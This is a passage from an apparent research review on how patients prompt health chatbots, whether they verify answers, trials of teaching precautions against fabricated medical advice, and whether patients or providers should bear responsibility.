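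For content-related requests, which include asking for references, income was a statistically significant predictor but education no longer was. Each step up the income scale was associated with about 22% more requests, and women made about 45% fewer than men. These estimates are rough because fewer than 70 people made any such request, and the true gap between women and men could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 67%. Familiarity with AI made no difference to these requests, although people who could identify more products that use AI were more likely to specify a style or length.

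### Real health conversations

Logs of real chats record what people type outside an artificial task, but researchers have mostly used them to study what people ask about. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) extracted about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each of the 25,000 user messages using a scheme they had developed with clinicians. The scheme has 32 codes, for things such as describing a symptom or asking about side effects, but none for asking for sources, adding a warning line or asking for a confidence level.

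The logs still suggest that users rarely ask a chatbot to check its own answer. In 55% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no follow-up such as "Are you sure?" The closest code, for users who doubt or disagree with an answer, appeared in only 2% of conversations even when counted together with expressions of fear or frustration. Gemini may have labelled some self-checks as requests for clarification.

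Paruchuri and colleagues also looked for leading questions, roughly the opposite of neutrally worded ones. About 23% of messages asking for treatment advice named a specific treatment that the chatbot had not just mentioned, as in "Will drug X work for my condition?" This definition is broad enough to include even the neutral version of the ibuprofen question, because it names ibuprofen. Leading questions are more worrying when the treatment is wrong for the patient. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions and agreed that 18 (24%) asked about an inappropriate treatment. In one, a parent wanted to perform a procedure on a child at home. The model's reply included a warning that only professionals should do it, followed by instructions for the procedure.

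These chats date from 2024 or earlier, and people who use a public research site may not be typical patients. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected newer chats for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories up to February 2026. These histories included 15,555 health conversations. The researchers classified the purpose of each conversation and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of the replies, but did not record which precautions users took.

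Their data suggest that many users do not follow some doctors' advice to keep to low-risk questions. About a third of the conversations concerned the user's symptoms or the care of a particular condition. Gemini rated 33% to 48% of these as high-risk, depending on the country and type of question, compared with 8% to 12% of conversations about general health information. High-risk means that the advice was potentially harmful, which includes failing to refer someone to a doctor, so the category is much broader than fabrication. In every country, more than half of the users had received at least one high-risk reply. Someone who takes precautions only occasionally could easily omit them when they are needed.

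Among regular chatbot users, instructions to the model are more common. Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 for its *AI Fluency Index*. In 30%, users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them. One instruction Anthropic suggests, "Push back if my assumptions are wrong", is close to a warning line, but the 30% covers every kind of instruction about the interaction. The conversations were not specifically about health. Anthropic included only those with several messages, which excludes the quick questions that dominate the health logs. It also warns that its users are probably early adopters.

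### Checking the answer elsewhere

Patients who never type a precaution may still check the answer with a pharmacist or on a hospital website. Checking doesn't remove a fabrication from the answer, but it can stop the patient from acting on it. Chat logs can't record these checks, so the evidence comes from surveys.

Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) has the most reassuring figure, reporting that 90% of people who use AI for medical information take steps to check it. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,057 US adults, including 1,285 such users. But no single kind of check was nearly as common, and only 37% of users said they checked the sources in the answer. Merck Manuals publishes medical reference works and has its own AI search tool, so it has an interest in showing that people want trusted sources.

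Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* draws on a December 2025 survey of 8,000 US adults. According to eMarketer's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*, 81% of the users in that survey took some action after getting an answer. Of those, 42% searched for more information to verify the answer and 40% consulted a healthcare provider, or about a third of all users in each case.

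KFF found a higher rate of contact with doctors in its poll from February and March 2026.

| Survey | What users said they did | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Merck Manuals | Talked to a health professional to confirm or clarify | 41% |
| Merck Manuals | Compared with another AI tool or website | 39% |
| Merck Manuals | Checked the sources in the answer | 37% |
| Rock Health | Searched for more information to verify | about 34% |
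| Rock Health | Consulted a healthcare provider | about 32% |
| KFF | Saw a doctor or other provider after asking about physical health | 58% |
| KFF | Saw a mental health professional after asking about mental health | 42% |

The KFF figures are higher partly because they include people who would have seen a doctor anyway. These patients may never mention the chatbot's answer to the doctor. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents (78%) had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional, although 62% were at least moderately concerned about its accuracy. A West Health survey with Gallup found that more than half of people who use AI for health information do so before or after seeing a doctor, but this doesn't mean the doctor checked the answer.

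All these figures are self-reported, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. Someone who has checked a hospital website only once can also truthfully say that she checks. KFF suggests that few people verify what they read because most are confident they can tell true from false. This explanation may be right, but the underlying poll asked only social media users how often they checked, so its low rates of checking can't be assumed to hold for chatbots.

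Young adults seem least likely to have a clinician check an answer. In KFF's March poll, 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice, and 21% had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards, which is more than half of the young users. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider. If Xue and colleagues' result for income also holds for patients, people who can't afford a doctor are also less likely to ask the chatbot for sources.

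### What helps and hinders checking

*Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of how people use these tools for health. Only six examined whether people verified the answers, while 19 examined whether people intended to use AI. In those six, people checked answers occasionally rather than routinely. They checked more when a mistake could have serious consequences or when they doubted the answer.

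A chatbot's design affects how easily people can evaluate its answers. In five of the studies Alon and Levkovich reviewed, people found this easier when they could see the sources, reread the conversation, or save and share it. Missing or unclear citations made it harder, and so did some voice assistants, because people couldn't easily remember and compare spoken claims. A chatbot also gives one finished answer, while a page of search results gives people several sources to compare. How well people could judge an answer also depended on their familiarity with the technology, their reading and digital skills, and their knowledge of the subject. Alon and Levkovich counted how many studies mentioned each factor, so their review doesn't show how much difference any of them makes.

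The time it takes to check citations is another obstacle. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said a major reason they turned to AI was wanting quick information or support, and checking a citation properly uses up much of the time saved.

Checking can also leave people unsure. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, describes one person who consulted AI, Google and professionals and was still confused about the cause of the symptoms. Another person found that Gemini suggested a disease ChatGPT had not mentioned. A second opinion can show that something is uncertain, but the patient still needs a way to decide which answer to believe.

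### What low uptake does to the benefit

If people who take a precaution are otherwise like those who don't, its effect on everyone together is

overall reduction = uptake × relative reduction

Suppose patients ask 1,000 questions that each contain an invented detail, and the chatbot accepts the detail in 660 of them, the average rate in the Mount Sinai experiment. If every patient added a warning line, that number would fall by a third, to 440. If only 7.2% of patients added one, it would fall by 2.4%, to about 644.

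This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the 7.2% applies to reference requests and the one-third reduction applies to the warning line. Nobody has measured both figures for the same precaution. The table also includes the 88% reduction from the later test of GPT-5.

| Uptake | If the line cuts fabrication by a third | If it cuts fabrication by 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
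| 7.2% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 17% | 44% |
| 100% | 33% | 88% |

The table includes the 1.6% row because uptake per person can be misleading. The 54 people who asked for references made only 68 such requests in total, in conversations that averaged more than five messages. If a precaution affects only the next answer, the share of prompts is the relevant figure, and the overall benefit is close to zero. The share of people is a better measure if the effect lasts for the whole conversation, as it might with a warning line in the first message.

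The 2.4% estimate could also be too high or too low because people who take precautions may ask different questions from those who don't. Someone who adds a warning because she thinks she misheard the name of a test is more likely than most to have a false premise in her question, so her warning is more likely to prevent an error than one added to a typical question. But if warnings come mainly from careful, well-informed patients whose questions contain few errors, the overall benefit would be smaller than 2.4%.

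At these levels, low uptake limits the overall benefit more than the strength of the precaution does. Using a precaution with an 88% reduction instead of a one-third reduction would raise the overall benefit from 2.4% to only 6.3%, while the benefit would reach 17% if half of patients used the weaker version. Low uptake doesn't reduce the benefit to a patient who includes the line, because other people's prompts don't affect her answer.

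## Whether teaching people to prompt improves what they get

More patients might take precautions if someone taught them to. Several randomised trials have tried to change how people question health chatbots or how far they trust the answers. None taught any of the six precautions or reported a fabrication rate, but they are still the best guide to what a short lesson can change and where conversations with chatbots go wrong.

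### A reminder to ask about risks

Rebitschek and colleagues first tested how much wording matters when researchers control it. In June and July 2024, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large about mammograms and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The questions covered six things people need to know before deciding on screening, such as the size of the harms and the meaning of a positive result. Each question had three versions that assumed different levels of knowledge. On harms, for example, the researchers asked about the disadvantage in the least informed version, for a probability in the middle one, and for the absolute effect in the most informed one. They ran each prompt 20 times per model, which produced 2,160 answers.

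Raters who didn't know the prompt or the model scored the answers on two scales. ebmNucleus, which the team derived from a guideline, focuses on what someone needs to make the decision, especially numbers for benefits and harms. MAPPinfo, an established checklist for health information, also covers matters such as references and conflicts of interest. Answers to better-informed prompts scored higher on both scales. But even with the best-informed prompts, answers from ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the possible points, and those from Mistral's model did only somewhat better. A patient who learned to prompt as well as the researchers would still have received substandard answers.

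The randomised experiment with 300 adults followed in October 2024, using the same three models. Participants could use up to four prompts to find out about breast or prostate cancer screening. The boost was a single sentence asking them to consider the OARS rule, which stands for Options, the Advantages and Risks of each, and how "Steady", or likely, those advantages and risks are.

Without the boost, the answers earned about 17% of the possible points on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus. The task partly explains these low scores. Participants asked about screening in general, but 18 of the 27 ebmNucleus points depended on details of a particular test, and the typical seven-word prompt could include few such details.

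The boost raised scores on both scales, by a similar amount for all three models. Rebitschek and colleagues give the size of the effect as partial eta squared:

partial η² = SS_boost / (SS_boost + SS_error)

SS_boost is the variation in scores associated with the boost, and SS_error is the variation left among people with the same model and instructions. The result was 0.05 for MAPPinfo and 0.04 for ebmNucleus, so the boost accounted for only 5% and 4% of the combined variation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the boost would get a better answer than one without it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the boost did nothing.

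The boost probably did so little because most people hardly changed what they typed. Prompts averaged 8.2 words with the boost and 7.3 without it. The standard deviation nearly doubled, from 3.4 words to 6.4, which suggests that a few people wrote much longer prompts while most changed little. Practice may not help much either. Among participants without the boost, those who consulted chatbots about health more often got worse answers than others with similar education and general chatbot experience. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to expect that people will learn good prompting through use.

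These results don't show how the boost affected fabrication, because the raters took hallucinated statements into account in their scores but Rebitschek and colleagues don't report how many there were. The boost could have increased them, since it encourages people to ask for numbers, and a model without the right figure may invent one. The trial also didn't test whether participants understood the answers or made better decisions about screening.

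### Teaching people which questions to avoid

Ayre and colleagues taught people when to use ChatGPT rather than how to prompt it. They recruited Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and analysed results for 592 of them. One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds and another saw seven images with the same messages. The control group saw a government infographic about healthy eating. Everyone then rated seven possible questions from 1 (definitely avoid asking ChatGPT) to 5 (definitely try).

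| Question for ChatGPT | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk, average of four | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Higher risk, average of three | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| – advice about a specific treatment | 2.24 | 2.50 | 2.98 |
| – interpreting a blood test result | 2.62 | 2.80 | 3.26 |
| – whether to see a doctor about symptoms | 2.39 | 2.76 | 3.13 |

Both lessons made people less willing to ask the riskier questions but no less willing to ask the safer ones. This is a good result for under four minutes of teaching, among people health education often fails to reach. But scores varied widely within each group, so perhaps a quarter of those who saw the animation still leaned towards asking the riskier questions.

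The trial measured intentions immediately after the lesson, and Ayre and colleagues warn that these may not turn into behaviour. Participants also had to stay on the page until the animation ended, while people scrolling through social media would not. No one sent a question to a chatbot, so the trial couldn't measure fabrications. If people did stop asking risky questions, they would avoid any fabrications in the answers but also lose the sound advice. The trial also didn't measure whether people who decide not to ask a chatbot if their symptoms need medical attention would call a doctor or just wait.

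A newer experiment suggests that lowering people's trust in chatbots is easier than improving their judgement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 384 US adults a series of cards about the risks of language models, with examples of bad health answers. Another 116 saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. All 500 then viewed the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2, and rated their trust in chatbots for health information.

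Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the cards and 3.13 without them. Confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Cards specifically about health lowered trust more than general ones. Adding an explanation of how the models produce errors, such as by generating probable text, made no clear difference to trust or confidence.

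The cards' effects also varied with how people did on a two-question test of AI knowledge. Those who did better were more confident about when to use a chatbot if they had seen the cards. Among those who did worse, the cards lowered trust more but didn't raise confidence. A warning may therefore be most useful to people who already know something about AI, and may only make others more suspicious.

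Lower trust protects a patient from a fabrication only if she would otherwise have believed it, and it can also make her reject good advice. To benefit overall, she has to tell fabricated answers from accurate ones, which is difficult for laypeople, as the detection test by Agarwal and colleagues showed. Zhou and colleagues did not test this skill. Their participants typed no prompts of their own, and the researchers did not measure fabrication in the five conversations.

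### Where conversations break down

Advocates of teaching people to prompt often cite an Oxford experiment that shows what a lesson would have to fix, although its participants were not taught to prompt. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

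| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group, who mostly used search engines or familiar websites such as the NHS's, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants chose the right level of care only about 43% of the time, with or without a chatbot.

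Some of the loss occurred because participants didn't give the models the necessary facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other participants narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

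Participants also missed relevant conditions that the models had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Command R+, which searched the web, mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers.

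Participants also devised their own strategies. One seems to have held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later. This is a sensible way to check a guess, but it deprives the model of information it may need. Two others appear to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some participants noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

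Better wording would not have fixed every failure. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These results matter because most experiments on the precautions involved no patients. In the Mount Sinai experiment, for example, the researchers wrote every case. Patients leave out facts that a researcher would include, and they may overlook the useful part of the reply. In the Oxford experiment, participants' final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the models' replies did. If that ratio held, a precaution that raised the models' figure by ten percentage points would raise the participants' figure by only about five.

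Some of the benefit of less fabrication might depend less on careful reading. If a precaution stops a chatbot from inventing the nine-hour rule for ibuprofen, the woman with back pain can't follow that rule, however quickly she reads. But if the precaution makes the chatbot point out that the "Harlow kidney test" doesn't exist, she has to notice and believe the correction to benefit from it. An experiment without people can measure whether the correction appears, but not whether it has any effect on readers.

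Researchers can't fill this gap by having another model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. The simulated patients also did well on different scenarios than real participants did. Their results were much more uniform, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

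The human participants only imagined having the symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. Some of the models' suggestions were wrong. In one conversation, a model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. But nobody counted how many details the models made up.

### Templates and questions from the chatbot

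If patients don't know which facts to mention, the chatbot could ask for them, and people seem willing to accept this. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google research that included three interview studies, found that laypeople valued clarifying questions about their own health concerns even when the questions delayed the answer by several messages.

Google has since tested a structured conversation in a randomised trial with people who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults had 866 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash between November 2025 and May 2026. The control group's chatbot had a short system prompt. The other participants used a chatbot with a longer prompt that told it to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to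 expect, answer health questions, suggest topics for the appointment and write a summary. Participants didn't have to learn or type anything special.

Doctors who didn't know the study's design rated 272 of the completed conversations. They judged 67.2% of the structured ones comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the control conversations. Ratings for medical safety were similar, at 93.7% and 96.4%. Of the participants who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% felt prepared for their visit with the structured version and 57.0% with the control version.

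This is the best evidence that a template can improve answers for real patients, though it comes from a company testing its own model on users of its own health app. The doctors rated safety and did not count fabricated claims, so an invented detail that seemed harmless could have been rated safe. There is also little evidence about what patients did next, because only 59 respondents had seen a clinician after two weeks. About 70% of them in each group said they had raised the topics they had prepared.

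The patients' ratings also did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations. Evaluating a prompting lesson by asking people whether it helped could therefore be misleading, because a patient can feel well prepared by an answer that a doctor would rate poorly.

An instruction to ask questions first may work on newer models too. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a short, vague message. In one, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. In July 2026, the researchers ran each case on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 conversations without the instruction, and in none with it.

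Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The other two asked less important questions. The patients were scripts or, in a further test, another model, so the study can't show whether a sick person would answer the questions or give up. Hua and colleagues measured the order and safety of the advice, not fabrication.

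Most other research on health prompts has the same limitation. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots*, a review of studies published up to October 2025, found only 12 that met its criteria, and few of those involved real users. Kopka and Feufel tested their care-seeking prompts on ten models without asking anyone to use the prompts. No trial has yet shown that patients who are taught precautions get fewer fabricated answers, though Flashman may be right that the public needs teaching.

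### The missing trial

To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to a precaution and measure both the fabrications in their answers and the decisions they make. The warning line is a good candidate because it is short and has a large effect in experiments without patients. A useful trial would have three groups, all using the same version of the same chatbot with the same search settings:

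| Group | What participants see | What the chatbot receives |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An unrelated tip of the same length as the lesson | Their own questions |
| Taught | A short lesson that recommends the warning line | Their own questions, with the line if they type it |
| Automatic | The same unrelated tip | Their own questions, always with the line |

Comparing the automatic group with the control group would show whether the line works on questions as patients really write them, and comparing the taught group with the control group would show whether the lesson is worth giving. If fabrication fell in the automatic group but not in the taught group, the lesson would have failed even though the line works. The researchers would have to analyze everyone in their assigned group, including people who ignored the lesson, because dropping those people would leave the taught group more careful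 than the control group.

Participants could listen once to a recorded consultation and then question the chatbot from memory, so that some would introduce false premises by accident, as patients do. Written scenarios would make the task too easy, because participants could copy drug and test names correctly. Some scenarios should lead to questions without errors, to reveal any overcorrection. Each scenario should end in a decision, such as whether to take a tablet tonight, for which doctors have agreed on the right answer in advance.

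The researchers would check the chat logs to see who typed the line. Pharmacists or doctors who don't know which group each answer came from would then check its medical claims, count the fabricated ones and grade how much harm they could do. They would score each answer's general quality separately. Participants would choose what to do and point to the part of the answer they relied on, which would help link a bad decision to a particular fabrication. Before participants left, the researchers would have to correct anything the chatbot had made up.

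Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. Suppose that 20% of control conversations contain a fabrication, that the line prevents a third of these, and that half of the taught group type it. Suppose also that 57% of control decisions are wrong, as in the Oxford experiment, and that four in ten of the prevented fabrications would have caused a wrong decision.

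| Compared with control | Conversations with a fabrication | People needed per group | Wrong decisions | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 20% → 13.3% | about 490 | 57% → 54.3% | about 5,400 |
| Taught | 20% → 16.7% | about 2,100 | 57% → 55.7% | about 21,700 |

Measuring fabrication is feasible at these hypothetical rates. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, so paying two groups of 2,100 would cost less than £10,000, although checking thousands of answers would cost far more. Measuring the effect on decisions is harder because most wrong decisions have causes other than fabrication. The researchers would need fewer participants if they chose scenarios in which the decision depends on the detail the chatbot is most likely to invent, such as how long to wait between two drugs. The result would apply only to decisions of that kind, and a separate trial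 would have to follow patients with their own questions to see how often such decisions come up.

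## Who should bear responsibility for preventing fabrication

Suppose the woman with back pain never asks a pharmacist. She takes ibuprofen nine hours after each lisinopril tablet, as the chatbot told her to, and ends up in hospital with damaged kidneys. The question of who was responsible could mean who should have acted to prevent the fabrication, who is to blame for the injury, or who should pay for it.

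The person who should take a precaution, the person to blame for a harm, and the party that pays for it can all be different. A pedestrian should look before she crosses, but if a speeding driver hits her, the driver is to blame and an insurer may pay. Likewise, one can advise patients to add a warning line to their prompts without blaming those who don't. A company might also owe compensation for a faulty product even if nobody there was careless.

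### Reasons to leave precautions to patients

Patients know things that no chatbot provider does. The woman knows what she takes, whether she has kidney disease and whether she has already had a tablet today. That is a good reason to ask her to mention these facts, but it has little to do with fabrication, because they don't tell her whether a dosing rule is real. The Oxford experiment also showed that patients can't always tell which facts matter, so the chatbot may have to ask.

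Adults are also entitled to weigh their own risks. Someone facing a three-week wait for an appointment can reasonably decide that a quick answer is worth the chance of an error. But she can only weigh risks she knows about, and she may accept that chatbots sometimes make things up without knowing that a particular answer contains a fabrication. Autonomy is a good argument against refusing to answer health questions, but a weaker one against building a precaution into the chatbot, because a patient who sees "I'm not certain this rule exists" can still ignore it.

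Providers of general-purpose chatbots can foresee health questions, even if they may not foresee more unusual uses. OpenAI estimates in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Copilot Health* that Microsoft's consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day. The argument that providers can't foresee every use is stronger for open-weight models, because people can run these without the developer's system prompt. In that case, whoever builds a health app on the model is better placed to add precautions.

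The best argument for leaving precautions to patients is that built-in caution can make a chatbot refuse or hedge too much. If a provider adds a warning line, this overcorrection affects every user, including people with no doctor to turn to. A patient who types the line herself can leave it out next time. The strength of this argument depends on how much overcorrection occurs, and Handler and colleagues found little in most of the models they tested.

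### Reasons to rely on providers

A provider can apply a precaution to every conversation at once. If each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users spent five seconds a week typing a warning line, the total would be about 320,000 hours a week. OpenAI could add the same line once, though it would have to test it and pay to process a little more text. Lawyers and economists often argue that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can do so most cheaply.

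Patients also can't tell which claims are fabricated. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) warns that answers may look accurate because they are detailed and specific. The invented nine-hour rule is convincing for the same reason. The woman needs a leaflet or a pharmacist to check it, and if she had consulted either first, she might not have needed the chatbot.

Relying on patients could also widen existing gaps, since people with more education tend to prompt better. In an invented example, two groups of patients both get fabricated content in 20% of their answers. Half of the first group but only 5% of the second type a warning line that prevents a third of fabrications. The rates fall to 16.7% and 19.7%, which creates a gap of three percentage points. If the provider adds the line for everyone, both rates fall to 13.3%. In practice, even a built-in line might not help both groups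 equally, because patients still have to notice and understand the correction.

Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that the patients who most needed reliable information might be the least likely to get it, because models were worst at backing up their answers to laypeople's questions from Reddit.

Finally, precautions are harder to take when a person is sick or frightened. Someone with a high fever may not remember a sentence they were advised to add to their prompt, let alone open three references. There is little direct evidence on this because the trials of prompting lessons mostly tested people who were not ill or were only imagining symptoms, but illness seems unlikely to make people more careful with prompts.

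### Warning lines as protective equipment

Safety engineers have long had to decide whether to change a dangerous process or tell people to be careful around it. Their usual guide is a ranking of protective measures called the hierarchy of controls. The version published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, has five levels. Measures near the top are generally more effective because they depend less on what workers do. This is one way to apply them to chatbots:

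| Level | Workplace example | Possible equivalent for a health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Train the model to abstain instead of guessing |
| Substitution | Use plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink | Answer from a trusted leaflet instead of from memory |
| Engineering controls | Fit a barrier or ventilation | Add a warning line to the system prompt, or check references automatically |
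| Administrative controls | Train workers and limit access | Teach patients to prompt, or to keep to low-risk questions |
| Personal protective equipment | Provide gloves and respirators | Have the patient type a warning line or check the answer |

Most advice to patients belongs in the bottom two rows of this ranking. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls Applied to NIOSH Total Worker Health®*, a companion model for workers' wellbeing, describes measures aimed at individuals as "the very last resort".

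Under the CDC's guidance, employers must still provide protective equipment while they develop better controls, when those controls can't reduce the danger enough, or when nothing else is available. That supports the Birmingham team's plan to write a public guide now instead of waiting for companies to act. But the CDC also expects employers to assess the hazards, train workers, replace worn-out equipment and monitor whether the programme works. A chatbot provider that only tells patients to check the answers has done much less, because it has at most given them a precaution without finding out whether it works for them.

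The comparison is limited because a factory worker has no use for toxic fumes, while a patient wants the chatbot's answer, which may be mostly right. Preventing every fabrication could mean refusing to discuss medicines, which would also deprive patients of sound advice. Providers also don't employ patients and can't supervise what they do at home.

A more serious problem is that a line in a system prompt is a weak barrier. The CDC looks for engineering controls that block a hazard before it reaches the worker, need minimal action from the user and don't interfere with the work. A built-in warning needs no action from the patient, but the model may not follow it, so it doesn't reliably block the hazard, and overcorrection interferes with the answer. When Sambara and colleagues told GPT-5 to look for false assumptions in real patients' questions, its answers barely improved, and classing the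 same instruction as a higher level of control would not make it effective.

The CDC also advises comparing a substitute's risks with the original's. Web search, for example, removes most invented references but can leave unsupported citations. The hierarchy can help identify better precautions to try, but only testing can show whether they work.

### Why the warning line might not be in the system prompt

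The Mount Sinai experiments raise the question of why providers should leave prompting precautions to patients if one sentence in a prompt cuts fabrication by a third or more. A company that knew of a simple, effective precaution and didn't use it would be hard to defend. Providers have at least four possible replies.

The most obvious risk is overcorrection. A prompt line that improves the score on the Mount Sinai cases could make ordinary answers worse, and the Mount Sinai experiments couldn't detect that.

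A provider could add the line only to conversations about health, because adding it to every conversation could interfere with other uses. For example, a novelist who invents a disease for a story doesn't want the chatbot to keep objecting that it doesn't exist. OpenAI can already identify some health conversations, because ChatGPT suggests moving to its Health section when a user starts one.

Adding a precaution to a prompt may make little difference if training has already taught the model to question doubtful details. OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians helped develop ChatGPT Health, giving feedback on answers over 600,000 times, and that it evaluates the underlying model with HealthBench. Many experiments also test a model through its API, where it may behave differently from the chatbot that patients use. However, although the physicians' feedback and the benchmark are evidence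 of effort, we can't tell from them how often the finished product fabricates.

The best-supported reply is that the line may do little for real patients' questions, as the results from Sambara and colleagues suggest. If those results are typical, leaving the line out of a system prompt is less scandalous than the Mount Sinai figures make it seem.

Providers could settle much of this by experiment. With users' consent, they could randomly add the line to some real health conversations and count both the fabrications prevented and the true statements wrongly doubted. The line would be worth building in if

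h × P > D

where P is the number of fabrications it prevents per 1,000 questions, D is the number of sound answers it spoils with needless doubt, and h is how many times more harmful a fabrication is than a needless doubt. The earlier rough calculation, with the average Mount Sinai effect and an assumed overcorrection rate of 2%, gave about seven fabrications prevented and 19 sound answers spoiled. On those figures, a fabrication would have to be at least 2.7 times as harmful.

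That seems likely for a question about combining two drugs, where needless doubt leads to a call to a pharmacist, but it may not be true for chest pain, where a hedged answer could delay an ambulance. A provider could use the line for drug questions and leave it out for chest pain, whereas a patient with chest pain shouldn't have to think about her prompt at all.

Outsiders can run parts of this test, but only the provider has the real conversations, the current system prompt and the ability to change that prompt for a random half of users, so it is fair to expect the provider to publish the result. If the line failed the test, publishing would also let patients know that they needn't type it.

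### What providers tell their users

The main providers' terms leave it to users to check answers. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before they use it. Anthropic tells users not to rely on answers without independently confirming them. Google, in its general terms, tells people not to rely on its services for medical advice unless the terms of a particular service explicitly permit it.

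| Company | What users should do | Most the company accepts it could owe | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluate answers before using or sharing them | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is more | Most disputes go to arbitration, with no class actions |
| Anthropic | Confirm accuracy independently | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is more | Users cover the company's losses from claims related to their use |
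| Google | Not rely on the services for medical advice | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

All three limits apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. For someone who had paid $20 a month for a year, the limits would be $240, $120 and $240. For a free user, they would be $100, $100 and $200, which would cover little of a hospital bill for kidney damage.

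OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, states that the company does not intend people to use its services to diagnose or treat health conditions. The same document tells clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product, to verify its information and use their own professional judgement. OpenAI therefore asks much the same of patients and clinicians, though only the clinicians have the training to do it.

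OpenAI has also prohibited using its tools for tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, said the aim was to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. The rule led to rumours that ChatGPT would stop giving such advice. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, denied this and said the model's behaviour was unchanged. A patient could therefore break the rule by asking a question that ChatGPT still answers.

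The health products come with similar disclaimers. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, though it can connect to a user's medical records and explain test results. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* suggests asking what "your symptoms might mean", then adds in a box marked "Important" that the product is not intended to diagnose. Explaining possible causes differs from making a diagnosis, but a patient who has just read a list of causes matched to her symptoms may not see the difference.

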